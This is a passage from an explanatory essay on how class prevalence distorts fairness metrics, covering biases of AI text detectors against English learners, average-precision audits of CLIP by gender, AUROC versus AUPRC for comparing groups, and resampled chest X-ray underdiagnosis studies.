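ZipPy's scores could mean that it labels nearly all text as machine-written or nearly all text as human, depending on which class Basu and colleagues treated as positive. Their paper is unclear about this. They write that Desklib's high precision confirms its reliability "in identifying AI-generated text when present", which suggests that machine-written text is the positive class. But they also warn that detectors with low recall risk "misclassifying human-written text as AI-generated", which is true only if human text is the positive class.

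They also say they evaluated the detectors only on the human-written texts. If human text were the positive class, precision would then always be 1, because every text labelled human would be labelled correctly. If machine text were the positive class, precision would be 0, because every text labelled machine-written would be labelled incorrectly. The printed values lie between 0 and 1, so the calculation must have included machine-written texts too.

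An appendix has a second table, for the machine-written texts. Most rows of the two tables are consistent if the positive class in each table is the kind of text named in its title. For example, for students who are not English learners, Desklib has a recall of 0.85 in the main table and 0.99 in the appendix. If it correctly identifies 85% of human essays and 99% of machine-written ones, then with equal numbers of each it flags 15 human essays for every 99 machine-written ones. The precision of its flags should then be 99 / 114 = 0.87, which matches the appendix. Machine text is also the positive class in the appendix's discussion, so human text is almost certainly the positive class in the main table.

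ZipPy labels nearly every text as human-written. In Standard American English and Gen Z English, it rarely flags human text as machine-written, but its recall for machine-written text is 0.00, according to the appendix. With human text as the positive class, its F1 would rise from 0.67 to 0.97 if 95% of texts were human rather than half, without any improvement in the detector.

F1 also ranks the detectors in the wrong order. For Standard American English, Desklib correctly classifies 35% of the human texts and 88% of the machine-written ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.62, compared with only 0.50 for ZipPy. Yet Desklib's F1 in the main table is 0.47, well below ZipPy's 0.67.

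The difference between the two readings is largest for E5, which has a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.17 for female students. Because the positive class is human text, this recall means that E5 wrongly flags 83% of the human essays. If the positive class were machine text, the same figures would mean that E5 missed most machine-written essays but wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of human ones. A school that misread the table this way could choose E5 for its high precision and then accuse most of its students.

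Some rows in the table don't fit either reading. In a test set with equal classes, precision cannot be lower than R / (1 + R), where R is recall, because false positives cannot outnumber the negatives, and there are as many negatives as positives. Radar's recall of 0.72 for Standard American English implies a precision of at least 0.42, but the table lists 0.32. Its precision for the other two dialects and for Gen Z English is also below the minimum. Either those rows contain errors or the test data for them were not balanced.

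### Desklib's results at 5% machine-written text

In the main table, Desklib has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.77 for English learners, compared with 0.99 and 0.85 for other students. A reader who assumed that machine-written text was the positive class, as is usual, might conclude from the 0.02 gap in precision that a flag is nearly as reliable for English learners as for other students.

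That conclusion would be wrong even under the reader's own assumption. In 100 pairs from learners, Desklib would flag 77 of the machine-written essays. A precision of 0.97 implies 77 / 0.97 = 79.4 flagged essays in all, so about 2.4 of them are human. For other students, 85 correct flags and a precision of 0.99 imply about 0.86 false ones. The false positive rates would therefore be 2.4% and 0.86%. At 5% prevalence, there are 19 human essays for every machine-written one, so the false flags count 19 times as much. Precision falls to 77 / (77 + 19 × 2.4) = 0.63 for learners and 85 / (85 + 19 × 0.86) = 0.84 for others, which widens the gap from 0.02 to about 0.2.

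Human text is probably the positive class, in which case a recall of 0.77 means that Desklib wrongly flags 23% of the essays learners wrote themselves, compared with 15% for other students. The appendix gives a recall of 0.99 for machine-written text in both groups, which is enough to calculate the precision of the flags.

| Positive class in BAID's main table | Measure | English learners | Other students |
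|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written text | False positive rate | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| | Precision of flags at 50% machine-written | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| | Precision of flags at 5% machine-written | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Human text (more likely) | False positive rate | 23% | 15% |
| | Precision of flags at 50% machine-written | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| | Precision of flags at 5% machine-written | 0.18 | 0.26 |

On the likely reading, the gap in precision at 5% is smaller, but the detector is much worse. Most flags in both groups would be false, and a learner who wrote the essay unaided would have almost a one in four chance of being flagged.

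If human is the positive class, the printed gap of 0.02 compares how often Desklib is right when it calls an essay human. Raising the share of human essays from half to 95% would bring those precisions to 0.998 and 0.999, shrinking the gap to about 0.001. If machine-written text is the positive class, the same change would enlarge the gap tenfold.

Rounding also makes the gap between the groups uncertain. If the precisions are rounded to two decimals, 0.97 could be anything from 0.965 to 0.975, and 0.99 anything from 0.985 to 0.995. With machine text as the positive class, precision at 5% prevalence could then be between 0.59 and 0.67 for learners and between 0.78 and 0.91 for others, a gap of 0.10 to 0.32. The range is wider for others because their implied false positive rate is so low: rates of 0.4% and 1.3% both give a precision that rounds to 0.99. A third decimal would narrow both ranges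 about tenfold.

The reported figures may not be accurate even to two decimals. Desklib's recall for the 52 ninth-graders is given as 0.99, but with 52 essays the nearest possible values are 0.98 and 1.00. Rounding matters little when human text is the positive class, because the false positive rate can then be calculated directly from recall. The precisions of 0.18 and 0.26 change by less than 0.01.

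These conversions also assume that 5% of essays are machine-written in both groups. BAID doesn't provide the true shares, which may differ. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* cites evidence that non-native researchers are more likely than native speakers to use AI to improve their writing. If 10% of learners' essays and 5% of others' were machine-written, Desklib's flags would have a precision of 0.32 for learners and 0.26 for others. The gap would reverse, although learners who wrote their own essays would still be more likely to be flagged. The false positive rate is a better measure of the risk to honest students than precision.

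### An audit of human essays alone

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) avoid the class-ratio problem by testing for bias only on human texts, where every flag is a false positive. They ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, of whom 10,664 were English learners. They presented the results at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026.

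Because the students differ in several ways at once, Stowe and colleagues used logistic regression to separate the effects. For each of the 16 detectors, they predicted errors from gender, race, learner status and economic disadvantage, along with the essay's length and perplexity. The four attributes gave 64 effects to test, so they lowered the significance threshold. They counted an effect as strong only if it was significant and the attribute accounted for more than 5% of the regression's explanatory power. Twelve effects met both criteria.

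| Attribute | Detectors with a strong effect | Group more likely to be flagged, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| English learner status | 4 | Learners, in all four |
| Economic disadvantage | 5 | Better-off students in three, disadvantaged students in two |
| Race | 2 | White students in one, non-White students in the other |
| Gender | 1 | Female students |

Only learner status shows a consistent direction. Ten of the 16 detectors were significantly more likely to flag learners and two were significantly less likely, counting weak effects. Most of the differences were small. The three largest were between 0.13 and 0.18, and the fourth strong effect came from a difference of only 0.016. An effect can therefore pass the 5% test without being large, because the test measures an attribute's share of what the regression explains, and the regression may explain little.

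A raw difference shows which group a detector flags more often, but with the controls, a regression coefficient shows which group it would flag more often among essays of equal length and perplexity. For Radar, White students' average score was 0.049 higher, yet the regression showed a disadvantage for non-White students. If detectors flag learners because their prose is predictable, as Liang and colleagues argued, controlling for perplexity also removes from the estimate part of the bias that learners experience. An audit should therefore report both figures, as this one does.

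When Stowe and colleagues divided the students into 16 subgroups by combining the four attributes, seven detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than other students, but only one did so for White learners. They conclude that race matters more than the first analysis suggested. Sample size may explain part of the contrast. The sample had 9,443 non-White learners and 1,221 White learners, so standard errors were almost three times as large for White learners, and the same difference was much less likely to be significant. In a separate comparison of racial groups, most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students and less likely to flag those by Black students. None of the differences were significant for the 208 American Indian and Alaskan Native students, which Stowe and colleagues rightly attribute to the small sample.

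They also asked three experts to judge a sample of human- and machine-written essays. The experts were right between 45% and 53% of the time and showed no significant bias. Stowe (2026) calls humans "inaccurate but even-handed" in *Is AI Text Detection Biased?*, a summary for the detection company Pindrop. The evidence that humans are even-handed is weak. Each expert judged fewer than 320 texts, with as few as 25 human essays from some groups, and the share flagged in a group of 25 has a standard error of about 0.10. Two experts' judgments differed by 0.15 or more between richer and poorer students, about as much as the largest gaps among the detectors.

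### Thresholds and types of writing

Desklib had very different results in the two studies. In BAID, its rate of wrongly flagging essays was eight percentage points higher for learners than for other students. In the study of human essays, the difference was 0.1 percentage points, although many of the essays came from the same collection as BAID's. The choice of threshold may explain much of this gap. Basu and colleagues used the default, while Stowe and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that its two error rates were equal on a validation set of student essays.

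*Who Writes What* (2025) sets each detector's threshold so that 5% of human texts are flagged overall, because default thresholds can produce very different false positive rates. In the results it reproduces from RAID, a benchmark for text detectors, a threshold of 0.5 gave rates from 0% for one detector to 99% for another. But a threshold chosen on one kind of writing may give a different false positive rate on another. The detector Radar flagged 3.5% of RAID's human texts at a threshold of 0.5, but wrongly flagged about 35% of the student essays in BAID.

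The choice of threshold can change which group seems disadvantaged. In BAID, Desklib wrongly flagged 80% of messages in African American Vernacular English and 65% of those in Standard American English. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) compares groups at thresholds where detectors catch 90% of machine-written text, and finds almost no false positives for African American English or non-native writers, and the highest rates for formal essays by native speakers. At thresholds that allowed 5% false positives on informal writing, the four strongest detectors flagged between 71% and 98% of one collection of formal essays. Converting precision to another prevalence can't correct for the effect of the threshold, because the formula takes the false positive rate as given.

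The difference is smaller for political writing. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) found in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* that detectors flagged liberal political discourse more often than conservative discourse. In BAID, Desklib also had a higher false positive rate for left-leaning articles (7%) than for right-leaning ones (5%), but its rate for neutral articles was the highest, at 11%.

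### What human texts cannot measure

Recall can't be measured on human texts alone, and a detector that never flagged anything would treat every group equally while catching no machine-written text. Stowe and colleagues therefore also benchmarked their 16 detectors on a balanced set of human and machine-written essays. DeTeCtive (MAGE), the detector with the largest gap between learners and others, flagged 13% of the machine-written essays (its recall) and about 14% of the human ones. Its precision was 0.47, so its flags were no use for telling the two apart. ZipPy, another of the four detectors with a strong effect against learners, ranked texts much worse than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.26. Across all 16, detectors that separated the classes better tended to show less bias, though the measure of bias in that comparison also includes the effects of length and perplexity.

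The benchmark's precision figures need the same conversion as BAID's. Desklib had the highest precision, 0.976, followed by Glimpse at 0.899. If only 5% of the text were machine-written, these would fall to 0.68 and 0.32.

There is also a mathematical reason to measure recall alongside false positives. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, shows that a detector's false positive rate for any group must be at least

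FPR ≥ TPR − D

where D is the total variation distance between the group's writing and machine-written text. This distance is 0 when the two have identical distributions and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If D is 0.6 for some group, a detector that catches 90% of machine-written text must wrongly flag at least 30% of that group's texts. A developer can lower that minimum only by catching less machine-written text or by giving the detector more evidence than a single document, such as earlier drafts.

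Garland recommends that universities measure the false positive rate on confirmed human texts from each group, and recall on a separate set of machine-written texts for the same type of assignment. BAID's machine-written texts would be a poor substitute for that set because they are rewrites of human documents, and essays a model writes from scratch may be easier or harder to detect.

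## Image recognition models compared by average precision

Image recognition models usually score each photograph for every object they can recognize, so measuring precision and recall takes a separate threshold for each object. Researchers often avoid choosing these thresholds by using average precision, which needs only the model's ranking of the photographs. But average precision, like precision, changes with the prevalence of the object.

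### Average precision on a short ranked list

Suppose a model ranks eight photographs by how likely they are to show an umbrella, and the three that do are at ranks 1, 3 and 6. The precision at each of these ranks is the number of umbrellas so far divided by the number of photographs so far. Average precision is the mean of these three values. It approximates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) because each umbrella raises recall by the same amount, here one third.

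If we replace each of the five photographs without an umbrella with four similar ones that have almost the same score, the list grows to 23 photographs, 20 of them negatives.

| Umbrella photograph | Rank among 8 | Precision | Rank among 23 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Middle score | 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Lowest score | 6 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 15 | 3/15 = 0.20 |
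| Average precision | | 0.72 | | 0.51 |

The model separates photographs of umbrellas from other photographs exactly as well as before, but its average precision has dropped by 0.21. If the short list contained photographs of women and the long list contained photographs of men, an auditor would report that drop as a gender gap.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 0.73 for both lists. In both, the model ranks 0%, 20% and 60% of the negatives above the first, second and third umbrellas, and AUROC is one minus the average of those false positive rates. Average precision can also be corrected without discarding negatives. Counting each of the 20 negatives as a quarter, as in the prevalence weighting of Siblini and colleagues, brings average precision back to 0.72.

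### CLIP on photographs of men and women

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) scores how well a photograph matches a piece of text, so it can search for any object a user can name. Hall, Gustafson and colleagues at Meta compared its average precision on photographs of men and of women for 408 kinds of object in *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023). They had about twice as many photographs of men as of women and did not equalize the class ratios. Many objects showed large gaps, including neckties, which had a higher average precision in photographs of men.

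Two other models built on CLIP had gaps in the same direction for many objects, and some of the gaps recurred in a second collection of photographs. The researchers took this consistency as further evidence of a fairness problem. But a difference in class ratio would also push every model's gap in the same direction, and would do so in both collections if, say, neckties were more common on men in both. Agreement between models therefore can't show whether a gap comes from the models or the test data.

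In *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), an overlapping team, examined the method itself and audited CLIP again on the same two collections. Visual Genome has 108,000 photographs in which people labelled the objects, and MS-COCO has 123,000 with captions and 80 object categories. Neither collection records anyone's gender, so the researchers inferred it from words such as "bride" or "son" and dropped photographs that matched both groups. They kept objects with at least 50 photographs in each group, which left 364 objects in Visual Genome and 72 in MS-COCO.

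The baseline used every remaining photograph. The final protocol fixed the ratio at one positive to five negatives for every object in both groups, and used equal numbers of photographs of men and women. Each sample was drawn at random with replacement, and the draw was repeated 250 times to obtain 95% intervals.

| Average precision for | Baseline | One positive to five negatives in each group |
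|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, dress, hair | Higher for women | Smaller gap or none |
| Earring, helmet | Higher for one group | Higher for the other group |
| All objects together | No significant gap | Significantly higher for men |

The first two rows come from Visual Genome, and the last applies to both collections. The final protocol also had stricter rules for assigning photographs to groups. For instance, it ignored the words "mother" and "child", which people had often used for pairs of animals. These rules affected average precision less than they affected recall and the false positive rate, so most of the change in the table comes from the fixed ratio.

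An invented example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose CLIP recognizes earrings better on men than on women, but earrings are much rarer on men. Suppose also that the false positive rate at every threshold is the cube of recall for men, which gives an AUROC of 0.75, and the square of recall for women, which gives 0.67.

| Negatives per positive | Average precision, men | Average precision, women |
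|---|---|---|
| 20 for men, 4 for women | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 for both | 0.51 | 0.36 |

In the unadjusted data, the model appears to perform better for women, with average precision 0.10 higher than for men, because it has fewer chances to rank an image without an earring above one with an earring. When both groups have the same ratio of positives to negatives, average precision is 0.16 higher for men, which agrees with the ROC curves.

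The rule about rare objects may help explain why the baseline hid a gap in favor of men. Because there are half as many photographs of women as of men, the minimum of 50 photographs per group corresponds to a prevalence twice as high for women as for men. The rule therefore tends to select objects that are relatively common in photographs of women, which raises women's average precision. Hall and colleagues don't test this explanation.

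Recall and the false positive rate changed much less when the ratio was fixed, but both require choosing a threshold. For each object, the researchers chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a fifth of the data. Changing the rules for assigning photographs to groups could therefore move the threshold, and the researchers suspect this caused some of the changes in these two measures. The best threshold for F1 also depends on prevalence, so an auditor who compares error rates under different class ratios should hold the threshold fixed.

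### Household photographs from four continents

Hall and colleagues also audited two conventional image classifiers, ViT (a transformer) and TResNet (a convolutional network), on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of people and household objects from around the world. Both classifiers had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to recognize a fixed list of objects. The audit grouped the Dollar Street photographs by whether they were taken in Africa, Asia, Europe or the Americas.

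In this audit, fixing the class ratio at one to four shrank the gap between continents for many objects in both models. For bookcases, the model with the larger gap in the baseline had the smaller gap at the fixed ratio. For shower curtains and combs, the fixed ratio changed how far apart the two models were. A developer who wanted the model with the smaller gap could have made a different choice depending on the class ratio.

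Some of the largest gaps in the baseline came from objects with very few photographs. Musical instruments, for example, had one photograph from Africa and seven from Europe. When a group has only one positive photograph, average precision is one divided by that photograph's rank, so moving it from first to second place cuts the score from 1 to 0.5. The researchers therefore dropped objects with fewer than 30 photographs in any group.

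A fixed class ratio could not correct for differences between mappings of Dollar Street's labels to ImageNet's. One published mapping pairs "parking lots" with "garage", and another with "parking meter". ViT's performance gaps for Africa were larger under the second mapping.

### When the class ratio comes from the collection

Hall and colleagues argue that in most image datasets, the share of photographs showing an object depends on how the dataset was built. If umbrellas are rarer in photographs of men, the resulting gap in average precision reflects that correlation between object and group, not the model's errors. They recommend comparing recall and false positive rates, or giving every group the same ratio of positives to negatives before using precision or average precision.

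This argument works well for Visual Genome, because nobody uses CLIP on photographs with that dataset's mix of objects. It is weaker for a photo search service whose users' pictures actually show more neckties on men, and weaker still when prevalence is a characteristic of the population itself, as with reoffending.

Fixing the ratio of positives to negatives can waste a lot of data because the group with fewer positives limits the sample size for both. Suppose 50 photographs of women and 1,000 of men show some object. With equal group sizes and a ratio of one to five, each draw contains 50 positives and 250 negatives per group, or 600 photographs in all. That would be about 2% of the 25,215 photographs in the earlier audit. Repeated draws use more of the collection, but each one is still small. Weighting the negatives would avoid this loss of data.

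Hall and colleagues also warn that resampling changes the distribution of the test data. Fixing the ratio for "tie" doesn't control how often suits appear in the photographs without ties. If suits are more common in the photographs of men without ties than in those of women without ties, and the model tends to mistake suits for ties, its false positive rate will be higher for men even at a ratio of one to five. They think controlling all such correlations is probably infeasible, since one photograph can show many objects.

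What the labels covered differed between groups. In Visual Genome, "necktie" included hair ties far more often in photographs of women than of men, and "base" usually meant a baseball base in photographs of men but the bottom of an object in photographs of women. About 30% of Dollar Street's shower photographs from Asia show a bucket or basin, compared with fewer than 5% of those from Europe. Some of the gaps that remain at a fixed ratio may therefore reflect differences in what a label means. Hall and colleagues use the gaps to choose which photographs to inspect, but don't consider them enough to certify that a model is fair.

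### Choosing a model by AUPRC

Developers also use AUPRC to choose between models. If AUPRC favors one group, that choice can change how well the deployed system works for each group. The test data then affect which model is deployed as well as its measured performance.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, start by writing the two areas in a similar form:

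AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / firing rate)

Both averages are over the scores of the positives, using each score in turn as the threshold. The firing rate is the share of all cases that the model flags at that threshold. In the list of eight photographs, the false positive rates at the three umbrellas are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, and the firing rates are 1/8, 3/8 and 6/8. The ratios of false positive rate to firing rate average 0.444. Multiplying this average by the share of negatives, 5/8, and subtracting the result from one gives 0.72, as before.

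Dividing by the firing rate makes errors near the top of the list count more. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a negative ranked directly above a positive. They prove that correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the mistake is higher in the list. In the umbrella example, swapping the photographs at ranks 2 and 3 raises average precision by 0.11, and swapping those at ranks 5 and 6 raises it by 0.03. Either swap raises AUROC by 0.07.

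Their third theorem applies this to two groups. It assumes that the model's scores are perfectly calibrated in the lower-prevalence group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are positive. As prevalence in that group approaches zero, the probability approaches one that the mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC the most lies entirely within the other group.

Calibrated scores for a group must average to its prevalence, so a group with few positives has few high scores. If 1% of a group is positive, at most 2% of the group can score above 0.5. Mistakes near the top of the combined ranking will therefore mostly involve people from the group with more positives.

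This theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give the size of the effect at any particular prevalence. It also concerns the single best correction, whereas developers choose between whole models that differ in many places at once. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that perfect calibration is a restrictive assumption and that the theorem doesn't account for differences in task difficulty between groups.

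### The experiments behind the theorem

McDermott and colleagues simulated model selection by generating scores for two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and an initial AUROC of about 0.85. In one experiment they corrected 50 mistakes, each time choosing the one that most improved the chosen metric. With AUPRC, the higher-prevalence group improved much more. With AUROC, the groups improved about equally, partly because every correction raises AUROC by the same amount, so the program picked one at random.

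A more realistic version of the experiment shuffled nearby scores in several random ways and kept the ordering with the best overall AUPRC or AUROC, 25 times in a row. Selecting by AUPRC lowered AUROC in the lower-prevalence group, while selecting by AUROC raised it in both groups. But each group had only 100 people, so at 1% prevalence there was about one positive case. The direction of the effect is clear across 20 simulated datasets, but its size may depend on these small samples.

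The researchers then used four real datasets, covering incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and deaths in intensive care. They compared groups by sex and by race in each, which gave eight cases. To make the groups equal in size, they discarded people from the larger one without changing either group's prevalence. They trained models with many different settings, including different weights for the higher-prevalence group, and tested whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to favor that group more than models with a high overall AUROC did.

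The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but AUPRC favored the higher-prevalence group more strongly as prevalences differed more. Across the eight cases, the rank correlation between the ratio of prevalences and the strength of this effect was 0.905 (p = 0.002). The cases come from only four datasets and are not independent, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence. McDermott and colleagues call the effect mild and suggest that the limited differences in prevalence may explain this. The largest ratio was 2.8, for income by sex, compared with 5 in the simulations.

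They also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC when classes are imbalanced. They found it in 424 publications, of which 167 cited no source for it and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Many authors appear to have confused the precision-recall curve, which can show useful operating points, with the area under it.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when a model's eventual use is unknown, when missed positives are especially harmful, or when several groups must share a scarce resource fairly. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. They don't object to reporting both.

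### AUROC or AUPRC for comparing groups

Later work mostly supports AUROC for comparing how well a model ranks people within each group. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading under class imbalance and criticizes AUPRC for mixing ranking ability with prevalence. *SubROC* (2025), a method for automatically finding groups a classifier serves badly, provides more direct evidence. Its searches with AUPRC depended on the groups' class ratios, while searches with AUROC found underperforming groups most consistently across different group sizes and class ratios.

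Auditors still compare groups by AUPRC. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, measures unfairness as the largest difference in AUPRC between groups. It argues that performance should be equal because no evidence suggests that some groups' X-rays are harder to classify. But even if all groups' X-rays are equally hard to classify, AUPRC will differ when the disease is more common in one group. A developer who tried to remove this gap could make the model worse for the group with more disease. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, still recommends precision-recall curves because AUROC can be deceptive when negatives are plentiful.

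That warning is well founded, although it concerns absolute performance more than gaps between groups. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, predicted which of 17,018 hospitalized COVID-19 patients in Brazil would need dialysis or similar treatment. About 9.5% did. The model's AUROC was 0.928, but it identified only 37% of these patients, and 54% of the patients it flagged needed such treatment. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 3%. The low recall results from the strict threshold, which neither AUROC nor AUPRC reflects. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early esophageal cancer, also criticizes both metrics because neither measures how many false alarms doctors would face.

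When the share of false alarms among flags must stay below a limit, *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) measures the highest recall achievable within that limit instead of either area under the curve. This is sensible for a single population, but it can mislead when comparing groups. The share of false alarms is one minus precision, which depends on prevalence, so a group with lower prevalence will usually have lower recall under the same limit even if the groups' ROC curves are identical.

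Other researchers have tried to make areas under the curve less sensitive to imbalance. *BenchX* (2026), a benchmark for cancer detection, uses a "balanced" AUROC that gives positives and negatives equal total weight, because tumors are more common in some of its groups than in others. This balancing has no benefit, because changing the total weight of each class leaves the ROC curve unchanged, and resampling the classes only adds noise. The benchmark also reports much lower F1 for patients aged 40 or younger, but part of that gap may arise because tumors are rarer in younger patients.

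The toolkit by Sutariya and Petersen offers the area under the precision-recall-gain curve, which rescales precision and recall relative to a classifier that flags everyone. Rescaled precision equals 1 − FPR / TPR, which does not depend on prevalence, but rescaled recall still depends on it, so groups with the same ROC curve can have different areas. Sutariya and Petersen note that the area is often undefined for small samples with few positives.

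AUROC calculated separately for each group also ignores how people in one group rank against people in another, a comparison that a hospital makes when it uses a single threshold. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with PREVENT, an equation for predicting cardiovascular disease, on 166,088 patients. Within groups, AUROC was 0.781 for Hispanic patients and 0.777 for others. A second, group-level measure used every pair of a patient who became ill and one who did not, provided at least one of them belonged to the group. On this measure, Hispanic patients had 0.710 and others 0.785.

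The group-level measure shows a difference that the separate AUROCs don't, but it also depends on class ratios. Suppose a group has 10 positives and 990 negatives, and everyone else has 100 and 900. Suppose also that AUROC within the group is 0.78, the group's positives outrank other people's negatives 60% of the time, and other people's positives outrank the group's negatives 90% of the time. The group-level AUROC is then 0.87. Keeping only 90 of the group's negatives lowers it to 0.75, because the pairs with the 90% success rate then make up a smaller share of the total. An auditor can avoid this by reporting the cross-group percentages separately, since undersampling changes them only by chance, but Wang and colleagues point out that the number of these comparisons grows with the square of the number of groups.

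## Chest X-ray models re-tested on balanced patient samples

Two groups can have the same AUROC but different error rates at a shared threshold, a possibility central to a dispute about chest X-ray models. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections from American hospitals, 707,626 images in all, and measured how often the networks called sick patients healthy. Only MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, recorded race and insurance. In that collection, the networks made this error more often for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, a public insurance program mainly for people with low incomes.

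The networks predicted "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the listed conditions. This label is the positive class, so a false positive is a sick patient whom the network classifies as healthy, and recall is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used the threshold with the highest F1 for all groups.

Groups with a higher false positive rate usually had higher recall too, meaning the networks were more likely to label these patients healthy whether or not they were. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of a directed error, since random noise would have increased both false positives and false negatives. Precision tended to be higher for different groups. A "no finding" result was more often correct for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. They attribute this to prevalence, because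 far fewer of the youngest patients were sick.

### Three differences between the groups

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the underdiagnosis study could not separate bias in the networks from differences in the data. Patient groups might differ in age, in how common each disease was, and in how accurately doctors had diagnosed them.

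In CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital, 7% of X-rays from White women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% of those from Black women under 40. If we treat that label as meaning healthy, the odds of being healthy are 3.5 times as high in the second group. Suppose an X-ray has features that are four times as common among healthy patients as among sick ones. The probability that the patient is healthy is then 23% in the first group and 52% in the second. Neural networks can estimate age, sex and race from X-rays, so a network may learn to give the patient in the second group a higher score for "no finding". If it does, recall and the false positive rate at a shared threshold would both be higher for Black women under 40.

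Misdiagnosis causes a different problem. Suppose an underdiagnosed group has 1,000 X-rays, 200 healthy and 800 showing disease, and doctors missed the disease in 80. The labels then show 280 healthy patients and 720 sick ones. A network that classifies every image correctly labels 200 patients healthy, so its measured recall for healthy patients is 200 / 280 = 0.71. A network that repeats all of the doctors' mistakes has a measured recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. An audit based on these labels would therefore rate the second network higher, even though it misses disease in 80 of the 800 sick patients.

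Resampling can't correct this, because the new sample contains the same wrong labels. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend re-annotating the images. They also note that software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and that its "no finding" labels in CheXpert had an F1 of only 0.76 against radiologists' own annotations. But the perfect network in this example has low measured recall in the underdiagnosed group, whereas the 2021 study found high recall in most of the groups with high false positive rates. Missed diagnoses in the labels therefore can't explain that pattern by themselves.

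### Equalizing race, age and disease

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), the same research group, Glocker, Jones and colleagues, then tested how much of the gap came from the make-up of the test data. They trained one DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR. They examined two labels, "no finding" and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which were both unevenly distributed in the test data.

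| Test data | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert: X-rays | 29,844 | 5,650 | 2,746 |
| Mean age | 64 | 61 | 57 |
| No finding | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| Pleural effusion | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| MIMIC-CXR: X-rays | 42,398 | 2,082 | 10,782 |
| Mean age | 66 | 65 | 61 |
| No finding | 29% | 32% | 36% |
| Pleural effusion | 27% | 28% | 17% |

Glocker and colleagues drew new test sets from these X-rays with replacement, so the same image could appear several times. In the new sets, the three racial groups had equal numbers of X-rays, similar ages and the same disease prevalence.

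| Label and test set | Recall: White, Asian, Black | FPR: White, Asian, Black |
|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert, original | 0.79, 0.80, 0.84 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.23 |
| No finding, CheXpert, resampled | 0.80, 0.79, 0.81 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR, original | 0.75, 0.74, 0.80 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.25 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 0.74, 0.73, 0.77 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.21 |
| Effusion, CheXpert, original | 0.77, 0.78, 0.71 | 0.21, 0.19, 0.16 |
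| Effusion, CheXpert, resampled | 0.78, 0.80, 0.72 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.18 |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR, original | 0.84, 0.84, 0.79 | 0.22, 0.20, 0.15 |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 0.85, 0.82, 0.80 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.16 |

For the "no finding" label, the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients disappeared on CheXpert and shrank from 0.06 to 0.01 on MIMIC-CXR. Glocker and colleagues suggest that the CheXpert gap came mainly from statistical differences between the groups in the test set.

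Resampling hardly changed the recall gap for pleural effusion. Recall here is the share of effusions that the network detects. On the resampled CheXpert data, the network missed 28% of effusions in Black patients and 22% in White patients. AUROC was also slightly lower for Black patients, at 0.85 compared with 0.87. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the networks detect effusion less well in Black patients. This holds for CheXpert but is doubtful for MIMIC-CXR, where Black patients had the higher AUROC on both versions of the test set. The network detected a smaller share of their effusions in MIMIC-CXR because it gave them lower scores overall, which also led to fewer false alarms.

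The confidence intervals for the resampled data are too narrow. For Black patients' recall on "no finding" in CheXpert, the interval shrank from 0.80–0.88 on the original data to 0.80–0.82 after resampling. An interval that narrow would require several thousand independent X-rays labelled "no finding", but the test set had only 312 from Black patients. The resampled recall of 0.81 is therefore uncertain by at least ±0.04. The effusion gap is better supported, because it was nearly four standard errors wide on the original CheXpert data.

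### Why equal prevalence leaves both rates alone

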